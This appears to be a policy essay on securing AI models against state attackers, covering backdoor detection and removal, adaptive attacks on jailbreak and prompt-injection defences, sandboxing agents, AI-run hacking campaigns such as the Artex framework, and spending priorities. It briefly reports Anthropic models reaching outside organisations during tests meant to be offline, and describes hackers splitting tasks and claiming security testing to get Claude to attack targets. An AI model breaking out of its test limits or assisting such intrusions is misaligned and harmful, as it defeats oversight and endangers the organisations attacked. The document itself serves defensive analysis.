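A government that buys or downloads a model usually doesn't get the training data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether someone without that data could find the trigger. They assumed the searcher could inspect the weights and knew what sort of bad behaviour to look for.

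The simplest method did best. It tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each set off the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. Methods that build up a suspicious input step by step never found the trigger.

Even 14 out of 28 overstates how well a defender would do, because the researchers had put the answer in the list. A longer trigger would also be much harder to find, since 24,000 candidate tokens make 576 million possible pairs and about 14 trillion possible sequences of three. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would be situations that the model recognises, which a list of words can't cover. In a fairer test, one team would plant backdoors of its own choosing and another would search for them without being told which models were clean.

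Some backdoors leave other traces. Many of the poisoned models became easier to jailbreak in general, and some scored noticeably higher or lower on a test of truthfulness. A developer can look for such changes by comparing a model with an earlier version it trusts, but an outside buyer may not have a trusted version to compare.

Other researchers try to remove backdoors without finding them. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes having an AI model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning, and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes training a model to neutralise triggers it has never seen. Both report good results. Rewriting should destroy a trigger that depends on an exact, odd phrase, but it may not help if the poison lies in the meaning of the text. The most effective documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues described the harmful behaviour in ordinary prose,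 and a faithful rewrite would repeat that description.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks. This shows how well it stops attackers who don't adapt to it. A state that wanted to manipulate a particular model would study the defence and then design an attack to get past it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attackers proposed an input, measured how close it came to working, and repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences.

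| How the defence works | Number tested | How often tailored attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions keep the model to its task and rules | 3 | More than 95 percent of the time |
| The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96 to 100 percent |
| A separate filter screens what the model reads or writes | 4 | More than 90 percent for three filters, 71 percent for the fourth |
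| A secret check reveals whether an input has misled the model | 2 | Every time for one; 76 percent for the other, or 95 percent once the attacker knew how it worked |

Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Two that rely on extra instructions let through as few as 1 percent in a test with a fixed set of attacks. One reason for the gap is that designers build a defence around known attacks and then test it on similar ones. Another is that a real attacker can keep trying. If each input has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 independent tries give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure and tailors the next attempt can do better still.

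Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests let them see a filter's confidence scores. A real attacker would often get less feedback and might be detected, so the results don't show how long each defence would delay a spy. But a state can afford the computing power, and it can often download or buy the same defence to practise on.

Filters are brittle against a state attacker, and combining several did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider them useful because they block some careless or opportunistic attackers.

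A better test would give skilled people full details of the defence and enough time to break it. In tests that compared human attackers with an automated search, the humans together got past every defence, while the search succeeded 69 percent of the time. Surviving such a test would not prove a defence safe, since a later attacker might think of a new attack.

### Laboratory and battlefield evidence

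Image recognition has a similar weakness. Researchers have known since at least 2014 that they can mislead AI systems by altering their inputs, and they have since done so with printed patterns. But they usually run these experiments in simulations or controlled environments. According to *SABER*, a programme page from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the risks to AI on the battlefield are largely unknown.

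Laboratory results could exaggerate the danger. A pattern that works on a clean image may fail at a distance, from another angle or when covered in mud. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that researchers usually have access to the inner workings of the AI they attack, which an enemy might lack. However, an enemy that recovers a crashed drone could test patterns on its actual software for months. As with stolen weights, the lack of public cases is poor evidence of what states can do.

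DARPA's SABER programme is supposed to provide better evidence. Over 24 months, teams of testers will attack the US military's AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises and try to combine several methods, as an enemy might. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to build tools and take part in field tests. The programme's full results are therefore unlikely before 2028, and DARPA may not publish them.

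The exercises will provide little evidence about the language models that armed forces might use for planning or intelligence, because DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories, as image recognition does.

The exercises would be most informative if the testers attacked each system twice, first knowing only what an enemy could observe from outside, and then after studying a captured copy for a month. The difference between the two success rates would show how much of the protection depends on the enemy never obtaining a copy.

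### Tracking and signing the training data

Some defences work even if the model can't resist manipulation. A developer can start by controlling the training data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends recording where all data came from in a ledger that nobody can secretly alter. Anyone who changes the data should cryptographically sign the new version. If the database fails an integrity check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and investigate.

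These measures can completely defeat one cheap form of poisoning. Some large datasets are only lists of links, and the web addresses in them can expire. An attacker who buys an expired address can replace the content there. The agencies say that enough addresses to poison a dataset often cost about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60.

To prevent this, whoever compiles the list can publish a hash of each item, a short code calculated from its contents. Developers then discard any download whose hash doesn't match. Knowing about the check doesn't help an attacker, because making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible.

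In a company's signed training pipeline, an intruder or a disloyal employee can't change the data unnoticed without stealing a signing key or corrupting someone who holds one. But a signature shows only that the data hasn't changed since someone signed it. Data that was already poisoned when the developer collected it will pass every later signature check.

Text collected directly from the web is the hardest to protect, since there is no trusted original to compare it with. The agencies suggest relying on material that appears on many sites, but a state can run many sites. They also advise organisations not to use web data they can't check, which would be very difficult for developers of large language models.

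They also suggest adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data. Results that Souly and colleagues published five months later cast doubt on that advice, since more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect the larger models. Filters would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, which is difficult if the documents look like ordinary prose.

Good records still help after a failure, because a developer that discovers a poisoned data source can use them to find out which models it trained on that source.

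### Limiting what a misled model can do

If a developer can't guarantee clean data or a model that resists crafted inputs, it should assume that an attacker will sometimes control what the model writes. It can then restrict the effects of that output. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a confined environment with as few permissions as possible, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm dangerous ones. They did not test these measures against their backdoor.

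Limiting what an AI agent can do works well even against an attacker who knows the limits. Suppose an agent reads email from outside the organisation, but the software around it gives it no way to send data out or delete files. No email can make it do either, however cleverly worded. The attacker has to find a flaw in the software that enforces the limits, or do harm through the actions the agent can still take.

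Those flaws do occur. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Permissions that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read secrets and send messages can leak the secrets. Separating such permissions makes the agent less useful, so organisations will be tempted to combine them.

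Human confirmation is less reliable. Many of the successful attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues looked like routine office procedures, and a busy person might approve them. Suppose someone reviews 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious. They will see a malicious request about once every 50 working days, and by then they may have stopped reading carefully.

Confirmation requests are more likely to stop an attack if organisations make them only before rare and irreversible actions. The requests should also show the exact action rather than the model's description of it, which the attacker may have influenced.

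An operator in combat may have only seconds to decide. If the AI mislabels something as an "enemy vehicle" and the operator sees only that label, they are likely to repeat the mistake. Seeing the original image as well gives them some chance of catching it.

### Independent sensors and fallback modes

A pattern that confuses a camera doesn't change an object's heat or its radar echo. Suppose a disguise fools the camera half the time and the radar one time in five. If the two fail independently, the disguise fools both 10 percent of the time. An enemy who knows about both sensors can build a decoy that imitates a vehicle's shape, heat and radar echo, but building one costs more than painting a pattern.

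This defence weakens gradually as the enemy spends more on decoys. But it could fail all at once if both sensors feed the same AI model, because a single backdoor could make the model ignore what both detect.

If a system acts only when its sensors agree, an enemy can stop it from acting by fooling just one of them. The system therefore needs a fallback mode, such as handing the decision to a person or sending a drone back to base. An enemy who knows about the fallback may trigger it on purpose. Losing a drone's help for an hour is usually better than having it attack the wrong target, but not if the unit it supports can't fight without it. Armed forces could find out whether their units can fight without AI by regularly training with it switched off.

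The fallback also has to work without the original model. All copies of a model share any backdoor in it, so thousands of them can fail at once, which soldiers seldom do. A state could save the trigger for the first day of a war and disable every copy that encounters it. Years of reliable service would be little evidence against such a backdoor, because nobody would have used the trigger.

These measures do less for a model that advises intelligence analysts, because it can do harm just by being wrong. One kind of backdoor that Hughes and colleagues built made models write negatively about a particular public figure when he came up, with no special trigger phrase. Depending on the model, the most effective version affected 55 to 100 percent of the answers about him. An analyst who read a few such answers might conclude that the evidence was against him.

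Checking one model's answers against another's helps protect against backdoors only if the two models didn't learn from the same poisoned data. Suppose an agency consults three models and follows the majority. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of carrying a backdoor on some subject, the chance that at least two of them do is 2.8 percent. If all three learned from the same web pages, so that a backdoor in one means a backdoor in all, the chance stays at 10 percent. Developers often train on much the same public text, so models from different companies may be less independent than they look.

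Analysts can also read some of the original reports and compare them with the model's summaries. If they choose 5 percent at random and a backdoor has slanted 100 summaries, there is a 99 percent chance that they will check at least one of the slanted ones. An attacker who knows about the checks still can't tell which summaries to leave alone. The analysts also have to recognise the slant, which is harder the more subtle it is.

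## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

RAND scored attackers in early 2024, when people still did almost all the work of breaking into a network. AI agents now do much of it. That could give a criminal group some of a state's capability and let a state attack far more targets at once. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them.

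The public evidence so far suggests that AI helps attackers more than defenders, mainly because it speeds up familiar attacks while many organisations still take days or weeks to install a fix. Leading AI developers are better placed than most defenders, since each has its newest model before outsiders do.

### Agents in real espionage

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It announced this in November and blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers told Claude that they were testing the targets' security, and split the attack into small steps that looked legitimate. Claude then searched for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data.

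Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic's AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the campaign and that as many as four break-ins succeeded. The percentage measures labour and doesn't account for judgement. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that people still decided at a few points whether to continue, and that Claude sometimes invented passwords.

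Outsiders could check little of this account. Fox Business reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risks, praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had noticed the attack, how it had identified the group and which organisations were on the list. A month later, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* still described fully autonomous attacks as out of reach, because hackers needed special tools, human operators or a way around a model's safeguards.

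In September 2026 Anthropic described a second espionage group, whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that got into Microsoft's email in late 2023. The resemblance doesn't prove who the hackers were, since another group could copy Midnight Blizzard's methods. The group hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts to spy on Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. According to The Straits Times, it also used AI to build a system that identified when security software detected the group's malware, then rewrote the code until the software missed it. Software that only recognises known malware is a weak defence against this method.

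### Artex

Anthropic could at least see what both groups were doing and block their accounts. Attackers can avoid that if they use Artex, free software that gives a language model hacking tools, a shared record of its findings and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. An operator types in a goal, and the agents work out the commands.

A developer known as Autumn-27 published Artex in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. Artex can run on American models, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that the FBI found attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's, which showed no sign of refusing if the operator called the attack a security test. Tighter safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop attacks run on Chinese models.

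The best-documented case is a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group used Artex against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries and American defence and semiconductor companies. The agents got into one Greek government body with authentication keys from a 2022 file. The victim had probably never replaced those keys.

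CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers were active inside nine of the organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the company told CyberScoop the hackers had compromised about 140, though it counted many of these with only moderate confidence. The success rate could therefore be from under 5 percent to about 70 percent. The increase in speed is clearer. CrowdStrike said that hackers working by hand type up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex could exceed 1,500.

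On 4 December the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that suspected China-linked hackers had used Artex, an AI-powered tool, to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. "Sensitive" doesn't necessarily mean classified. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says that China denied the accusation and the FBI declined to comment. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* adds that the extent of the breaches is unclear, though specialists thought it unusual to see so many at once.

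Artex works largely by trying known flaws that the target has not fixed. CISA had warned on 30 November that such tools were behind numerous incidents at federal agencies and elsewhere. But MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that, according to CISA, the tools changed neither the attackers' techniques nor the flaws they used. The breaches are therefore better evidence of neglected maintenance than of AI defeating strong protection.

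Artex is also noisy. Its agents send bursts of requests and touch almost everything they find, so the decoy weights that Anthropic planned to plant should catch them more often than they would catch a patient spy. But states probably won't stay noisy for long, since Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's monitoring software, and the Russian-style group automated its efforts to avoid detection.

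### What simulated networks measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the best models could do by letting them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

| Result in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
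|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

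The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of progress by itself. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45 percent chance of success on each run, their scores over ten runs would differ by at least three about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is a clearer sign of progress.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026).

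The first two ranges had serious limits as tests because the networks were small, nobody defended them, and the model began with access already gained. The Zero Energy range, whose results AISI published on 1 December, removed some of these limits. It has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that blocks suspicious activity. AISI did not build in a route through it. The models started without login details and had to obtain the administrator's scrambled password for the research area. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

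But Zero Energy still had no security team, human or AI, to detect and respond to intruders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main password protections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services without breaking into the outer machines. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). The NCSC also thought that many real networks were less secure than the simulated one.

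The lack of defenders on the range could matter a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6, and a good defensive team might find the intruder in that time. If the team had a 10 percent chance of doing so each hour, a figure invented for illustration, the faster model would finish unnoticed about 20 percent of the time and the slower one about 1 percent. A faster model can therefore be much more dangerous, even if both models solve the undefended range every time.

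### Whether amateurs can now attack like states

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, and even an amateur attacker (OC1 on RAND's scale) has up to $1,000 and several days. An amateur can't normally get such a model without its safeguards, but might be able to download a comparable open one later. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found in July that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The lag on the ranges was about seven months, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if the lag holds, open models could match it between January and April 2027.

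Some less capable attackers are already benefiting. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China, with no confirmed link to a state, probably used Artex to attack South Korean financial institutions. The FBI says that attacks on such institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group called the Vapor Panda campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers, whereas CrowdStrike describes Vapor Panda as an experienced group. Both agree that a person was still directing the attacks.

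Even with AI, an amateur is less capable than a state. Most of the nine attack vectors that RAND thought infeasible for criminals involve people, buildings or hardware. AI can help analyse a machine's stray signals or write a false CV, but someone still has to place the sensor or turn up for work at the data centre. AI narrows the gap most for purely digital attacks, which include many of the vectors already open to crime syndicates.

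AI helps states by reducing the staff time each extra target takes. One intrusion by Vapor Panda used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost only $1,400, and the group may have paid less by running models on its own machines.

AI may also reduce the protection that comes from having unusual systems. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that agents can now give every obscure program the close attention that skilled hackers used to save for valuable targets. The Zero Energy result supports his argument, because the models worked out a route that nobody had planted.

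AI helps attackers more against defences that need someone to notice an alarm and react than against physical limits on data transfer. Google has seen AI agents get from a first stolen account to deep access in 15 minutes, though about four hours was typical and protective software stopped some of their attempts to spread, according to @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* (2026). But a thief still has to move the model weights out, and a physical limit of 10 kilobytes a second on outgoing data slows an AI as much as a person.

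### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

AI is getting better at finding flaws. The security testing company XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, or 55 percent fewer when it could also read the source code. Access to source code gives defenders an advantage, because a company can show a model all its private code while an outside attacker usually has to study the finished program. Defenders don't have this advantage with open-source software, because anyone can read the code.

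A flaw remains useful to attackers until users install the fix, and publishing it can help attackers by showing them where to look. CrowdStrike (2026) examined attacks in the first half of the year on flaws with published, working attack code, and 88 percent of those it saw came within 48 hours of the code's publication. Two Chinese groups attacked one critical flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure.

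Many defenders move more slowly than that. Forkast (2026) reports that a CISA directive of June 2026 gives US federal agencies 3, 14 or 60 days to install a fix, depending on the risk. Even the shortest deadline is a day longer than the 48 hours within which most of those attacks came. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours. As AI helps find more flaws, defenders also have more fixes to install, and rushing them can cause outages.

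An AI developer that installed every update within hours would also be more exposed to poisoned ones. The Axios attack reached OpenAI because an automated process ran a new version of a library too soon. A developer could instead rush only the updates that fix a serious known flaw, have a model compare the old and new code, and wait a few days before installing the rest.

Early access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic gave the newer version of Mythos Preview to selected partners, and open models take at least four months to catch up. Suppose a software maker finds a flaw in the first month, spends two months fixing it, and its slowest customers take another 60 days to install the fix. If open models catch up in four months, some machines will still be exposed for a month after that. A state that steals the model or builds its own won't have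 to wait four months.

Leading AI developers have an advantage over other defenders because they can use an unreleased model to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. They should also be able to install fixes faster than a company that relies on thousands of customers to install them. But a model can only inspect the systems its owner shows it, and the owner may have forgotten about an old key or test account.

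Verified code could be a more lasting improvement. A programmer writes a precise description of what a program must do, then proves mathematically that the code always does it. AI could write many of the proofs, and a separate program can check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. For a small, critical program, such as one that controls what leaves the enclave where a model's weights are stored, this can rule out whole classes of flaws, including ones nobody has thought of. Verification doesn't protect against a mistake in the description, a tampered chip or an employee who misuses legitimate access.

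FutureScot reports that the NCSC plans a national "Cyber Shield" that would use AI agents to identify and respond to attacks. Faster detection alone won't be enough if people take too long to act on it. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to disconnect an important system may take an hour. Organisations could let AI isolate a machine without human approval, but an attacker could then set off false alarms to shut down the defender's own work.

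### The NSA's warning about encryption

AI can also find weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data, as the NSA warned on 2 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies backed its call to upgrade encryption, according to AP's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The NSA did not describe the discoveries that AI companies had reported to it. Officials said the risk was not immediate, which suggests that attackers can't easily use the discoveries yet.

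The risk to encrypted weights depends a lot on which kind of encryption is affected. Developers normally encrypt large files with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt them. Public-key encryption uses one public key and one secret key. Two machines can use it to agree on a symmetric key over a network, and developers use related methods to sign software and records.

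If the discoveries affect only public-key methods, a thief still can't directly read a stolen file of encrypted weights. But a state that had recorded the traffic in which two machines agreed on the key might be able to work out that key. It might also forge the signatures that identify approved software, genuine enclaves and unaltered training data. With forged signatures, it might not need to decrypt anything, because it could get its own program accepted on the machines where the weights are already readable.

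A broken symmetric cipher would be worse for stored weights, because every backup encrypted with it would become readable. In 2024 the NSA advised organisations to encrypt model weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, according to IT Brew's *NSA rolls out security guidance for companies using AI systems* (2024). The module protects keys from theft, but it doesn't help if an attacker can calculate the key or decrypt the weights without it.

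A mathematical weakness doesn't necessarily make an attack practical. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A discovery that cut the number an attacker had to try to 2¹²⁸ would be an enormous mathematical advance, but a machine trying a trillion trillion keys a second would still need about 11 million years to try them all.

The NSA also said that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. This is less dangerous for model weights than for diplomatic secrets, because most models lose their lead within a year. The danger is greater if the discoveries lead to a practical attack within months, or if a model has dangerous abilities that no open model matches.

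Developers can prepare without knowing the details. They can limit where encrypted copies of the weights go and who can take them, as if a thief could read them. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices on every link. These should use different mathematical methods as well as come from different companies, or one discovery could defeat both. Developers should also replace threatened signature methods early, because an attacker who can forge a signature doesn't have to wait for old data to become readable.

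### What would show the balance moving

AISI could repeat the Zero Energy test with an experienced security team on duty. If the models still reached the administrator's password before the team removed them, the case that AI helps attackers more would be much stronger. If a team using AI stopped nearly every run without shutting down the network, that would be evidence that AI helps defenders more.

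AISI has not measured how much the models in the Zero Energy test would help a human attacker. To test whether AI makes amateurs more dangerous, it could give one group of amateurs an open model and another group only ordinary hacking tools, then compare how far each group got. It should repeat the comparison with experts, since a model that helped experts far more would mainly strengthen states.

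Researchers could also estimate how many flaws remain for attackers to find. Suppose two teams search the same program independently. One finds 60 serious flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. If all flaws are equally easy to find, the program has about 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The teams have found 80 of them, so about 20 remain. Similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so the teams should use different methods. If the estimated number remaining fell with each new version of the program, attackers would have fewer flaws to find. If it stayed the same despite thousands of fixes, programmers would be adding flaws as fast as AI removed them.

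The time between a flaw's disclosure and its repair is easier to track. Defenders would be gaining if most exposed machines had the fix before the first attack, even if total attacks rose. If attackers kept breaking into up-to-date systems, they would be gaining, because they would be finding flaws that the defenders' own models had missed.

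## How judgements about fragile defences direct security spending

As AI helps attackers and defenders find flaws faster, developers will learn of more weaknesses than they can afford to fix at once. A developer that doubts one of its defences can repair it, put another behind it or spend the money elsewhere. The best choice depends on how the defence fails, what other routes an attacker has and how often attackers try.

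### Three illustrative sums

Suppose a state has five routes to a model's weights, such as a bribed employee or a poisoned software update, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of working. The 10 percent is invented, because nobody has measured the real chances. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Closing one route completely lowers it to 34 percent, while halving the chance on all five lowers it to 23 percent. The second reduction is more than two and a half times as large, so the developer should prefer it even at two and a half times the price.

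This favours modest improvements to many routes over closing one completely, but only if no route is much worse than the rest. If one route had a 30 percent chance of success and the other four had 3 percent each, the total would be 38 percent, and closing the worst route would cut it to 11 percent. The routes may also not be independent. If all five have a 10 percent chance but depend on the same administrator's account, they succeed or fail together, and the total is 10 percent. Securing the account would then close all five, whereas closing a single route would leave the total unchanged.

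The second calculation is for defences in which an attacker has to get past every layer. Suppose an attacker beats each of three layers 30 percent of the time. If the layers are independent, all three fail 2.7 percent of the time. Now suppose that in 10 percent of cases a shared flaw, such as a stolen key that every layer accepts, defeats all three. The chance of a breach rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027, or about 12 percent. Adding a fourth layer that accepts the same key would lower it only to 11 percent, but halving the chance of the shared flaw would lower it to under 8 percent. A developer should therefore find out what its existing layers have in common before buying another.

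The third calculation concerns repeated attempts. If a defence stops 98 percent of operations, the chance that at least one of 50 independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. Halving each operation's chance of success lowers this to 39 percent. Cutting the number of operations to ten instead lowers it to 18 percent. A state might try less often if it feared punishment, or if each failure exposed a zero-day that it wanted to use elsewhere. Threats of punishment and good detection can therefore reduce the risk more than another improvement to the defence.

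The 64 percent figure assumes that attempts are independent, and it could be too high or too low if they aren't. If the 2 percent is the chance that the defence has a flaw any competent attacker would find, the overall chance that an attack succeeds stays at 2 percent however many attackers try. If attackers learn from each failure, it could be well above 64 percent.

### How experts ranked the options

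Developers don't have the numbers that these sums need, so they have to rely on judgement. *AI Security Priorities* collected expert judgements about the whole field. Researchers from RAND and Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, invited 30 experts to scoping interviews and interviewed five. From this they drew up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and marked each project from 1 to 5 for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. The researchers combined the results in a formula:

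cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort here includes difficulty and coordination as well as money. The last term divides the credit equally among projects, so a new project that joins nine others is credited with a tenth of the value.

The researchers converted importance marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. A 5 therefore counts as much as ten 4s, and the average mostly reflects the share of people who gave the top mark. The researchers didn't publish individual marks, but each published average and spread below fits only one set of whole-number marks. The second, third and fifth columns are calculated from those sets.

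| Project | People who marked it | Top marks | Importance score | Plain average of the 1 to 5 marks | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 9 | 4 | 46.9 | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| Confidential computing | 11 | 4 | 42.7 | 4.4 | 0.02 |
| Assessment and auditing of AI companies | 12 | 4 | 36.8 | 3.8 | 1.74 |
| Secure weight module | 13 | 4 | 35.5 | 4.0 | 0.03 |
| Specifications for top-tier security testing | 13 | 2 | 18.0 | 3.3 | 1.27 |
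| Online hub of security resources | 12 | 1 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 2.29 |

The first four projects in the ranking each got four top marks. Deterrence ranked first among them because fewer people rated it. On a simple average, confidential computing, which nobody rated below 4, would rank above deterrence. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that governments should prioritise deterrence over hardware.

The published rankings also contain inconsistencies. The chapter on deterrence is labelled "Importance #10", but the summary tables and Appendix B rank it first. The secure weight module is ninth in Appendix B but eighth in the main list, because the researchers merged two projects on sharing information. Auditing would rank second for cost-effectiveness, but it is listed only under importance. Confidential computing, however, is fourth throughout.

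Some of the people behind the agenda could profit from it. Three of its 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of those three founded the company and own shares in it. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The authors disclosed these interests, and reviewers with no financial stake looked for signs of bias.

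Workshop participants, not the authors, gave the importance marks. But Irregular's researchers helped design the process, and auditing and security testing, which the company sells, scored second and third for cost-effectiveness. That score can also change a lot with the number of existing efforts counted. A project's score would have halved if the researchers had found three existing efforts instead of one. These scores shouldn't be the main reason to test defences independently, though there are good reasons to do so.

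### Why the hardware scores so low

Neither hardware measure is in the top ten for cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing scores lowest of the 20 projects with published figures, at less than a hundredth of the resource hub's score. Dividing each project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives a combined figure for effort and existing work. This figure is about 4 for the hub, 1,200 for the weight module and 2,000 for confidential computing, although rounding makes the last two very approximate. Confidential computing's figure is high partly because large companies are already working on it, including Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic.

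The gap means experts thought the hardware was valuable but expected one more project to achieve little for the effort. A small charity choosing what to fund should probably prefer the hub or a set of testing standards. A developer expecting a top-priority state operation needs more than cheap projects, because no number of them will stop someone with physical access from reading the weights. Cost-effectiveness helps decide what to buy first when money is short, but the developer also has to know whether everything it can afford will be enough.

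The formula also works poorly for brittle defences. It gives a project equal credit for fixing the first serious flaw in a chip or the last, even though a state may need only one flaw. The importance marks, on the other hand, could be too high if people were imagining a finished product that worked. *AI Security Priorities* cites estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop tamper resistance against states, and describes the complete module as probably several years from production.

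### What each view would buy

| View | What it would buy first | When the money would be wasted |
|---|---|---|
| State-proof protection can be built | Secure buildings and chips, which take years to prepare | The design has a flaw that testing missed, or the site opens too late |
| Defence must be backed by deterrence | Officials' time, better attribution and plans for recovery | Nobody notices the theft |
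| Raise attackers' costs now | Basic measures across the whole company | A leading state makes the developer a top priority |

The first view is by far the most expensive. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities in the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes starting with small pilot sites that run trained models but don't train new ones. These would show which parts of the design fail before the government paid for the rest, and they could take in a model at short notice if its developer found it dangerous. Starting small makes sense for a defence that might prove brittle, because a pilot that fails would waste far less money than a full-scale data centre.

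Supporters and sceptics may also disagree about how long SL5 would take. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but would need at least five years and government help to reach SL5. On that estimate, a developer that started in mid-2026 would reach SL5 no earlier than mid-2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. The longer estimate is a reason to start the slow work sooner, but it also means that developers must rely on something else for longer.

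Basic security is the easiest to justify. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the two lowest levels of protection for research insights follow ordinary good practice and add little work. A developer can also choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth level for weights and only the second for insights, if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights. The first sum supports this approach as long as the developer knows which attack routes are worst. Basic measures do much less against routes that only states can use, such as altered chips.

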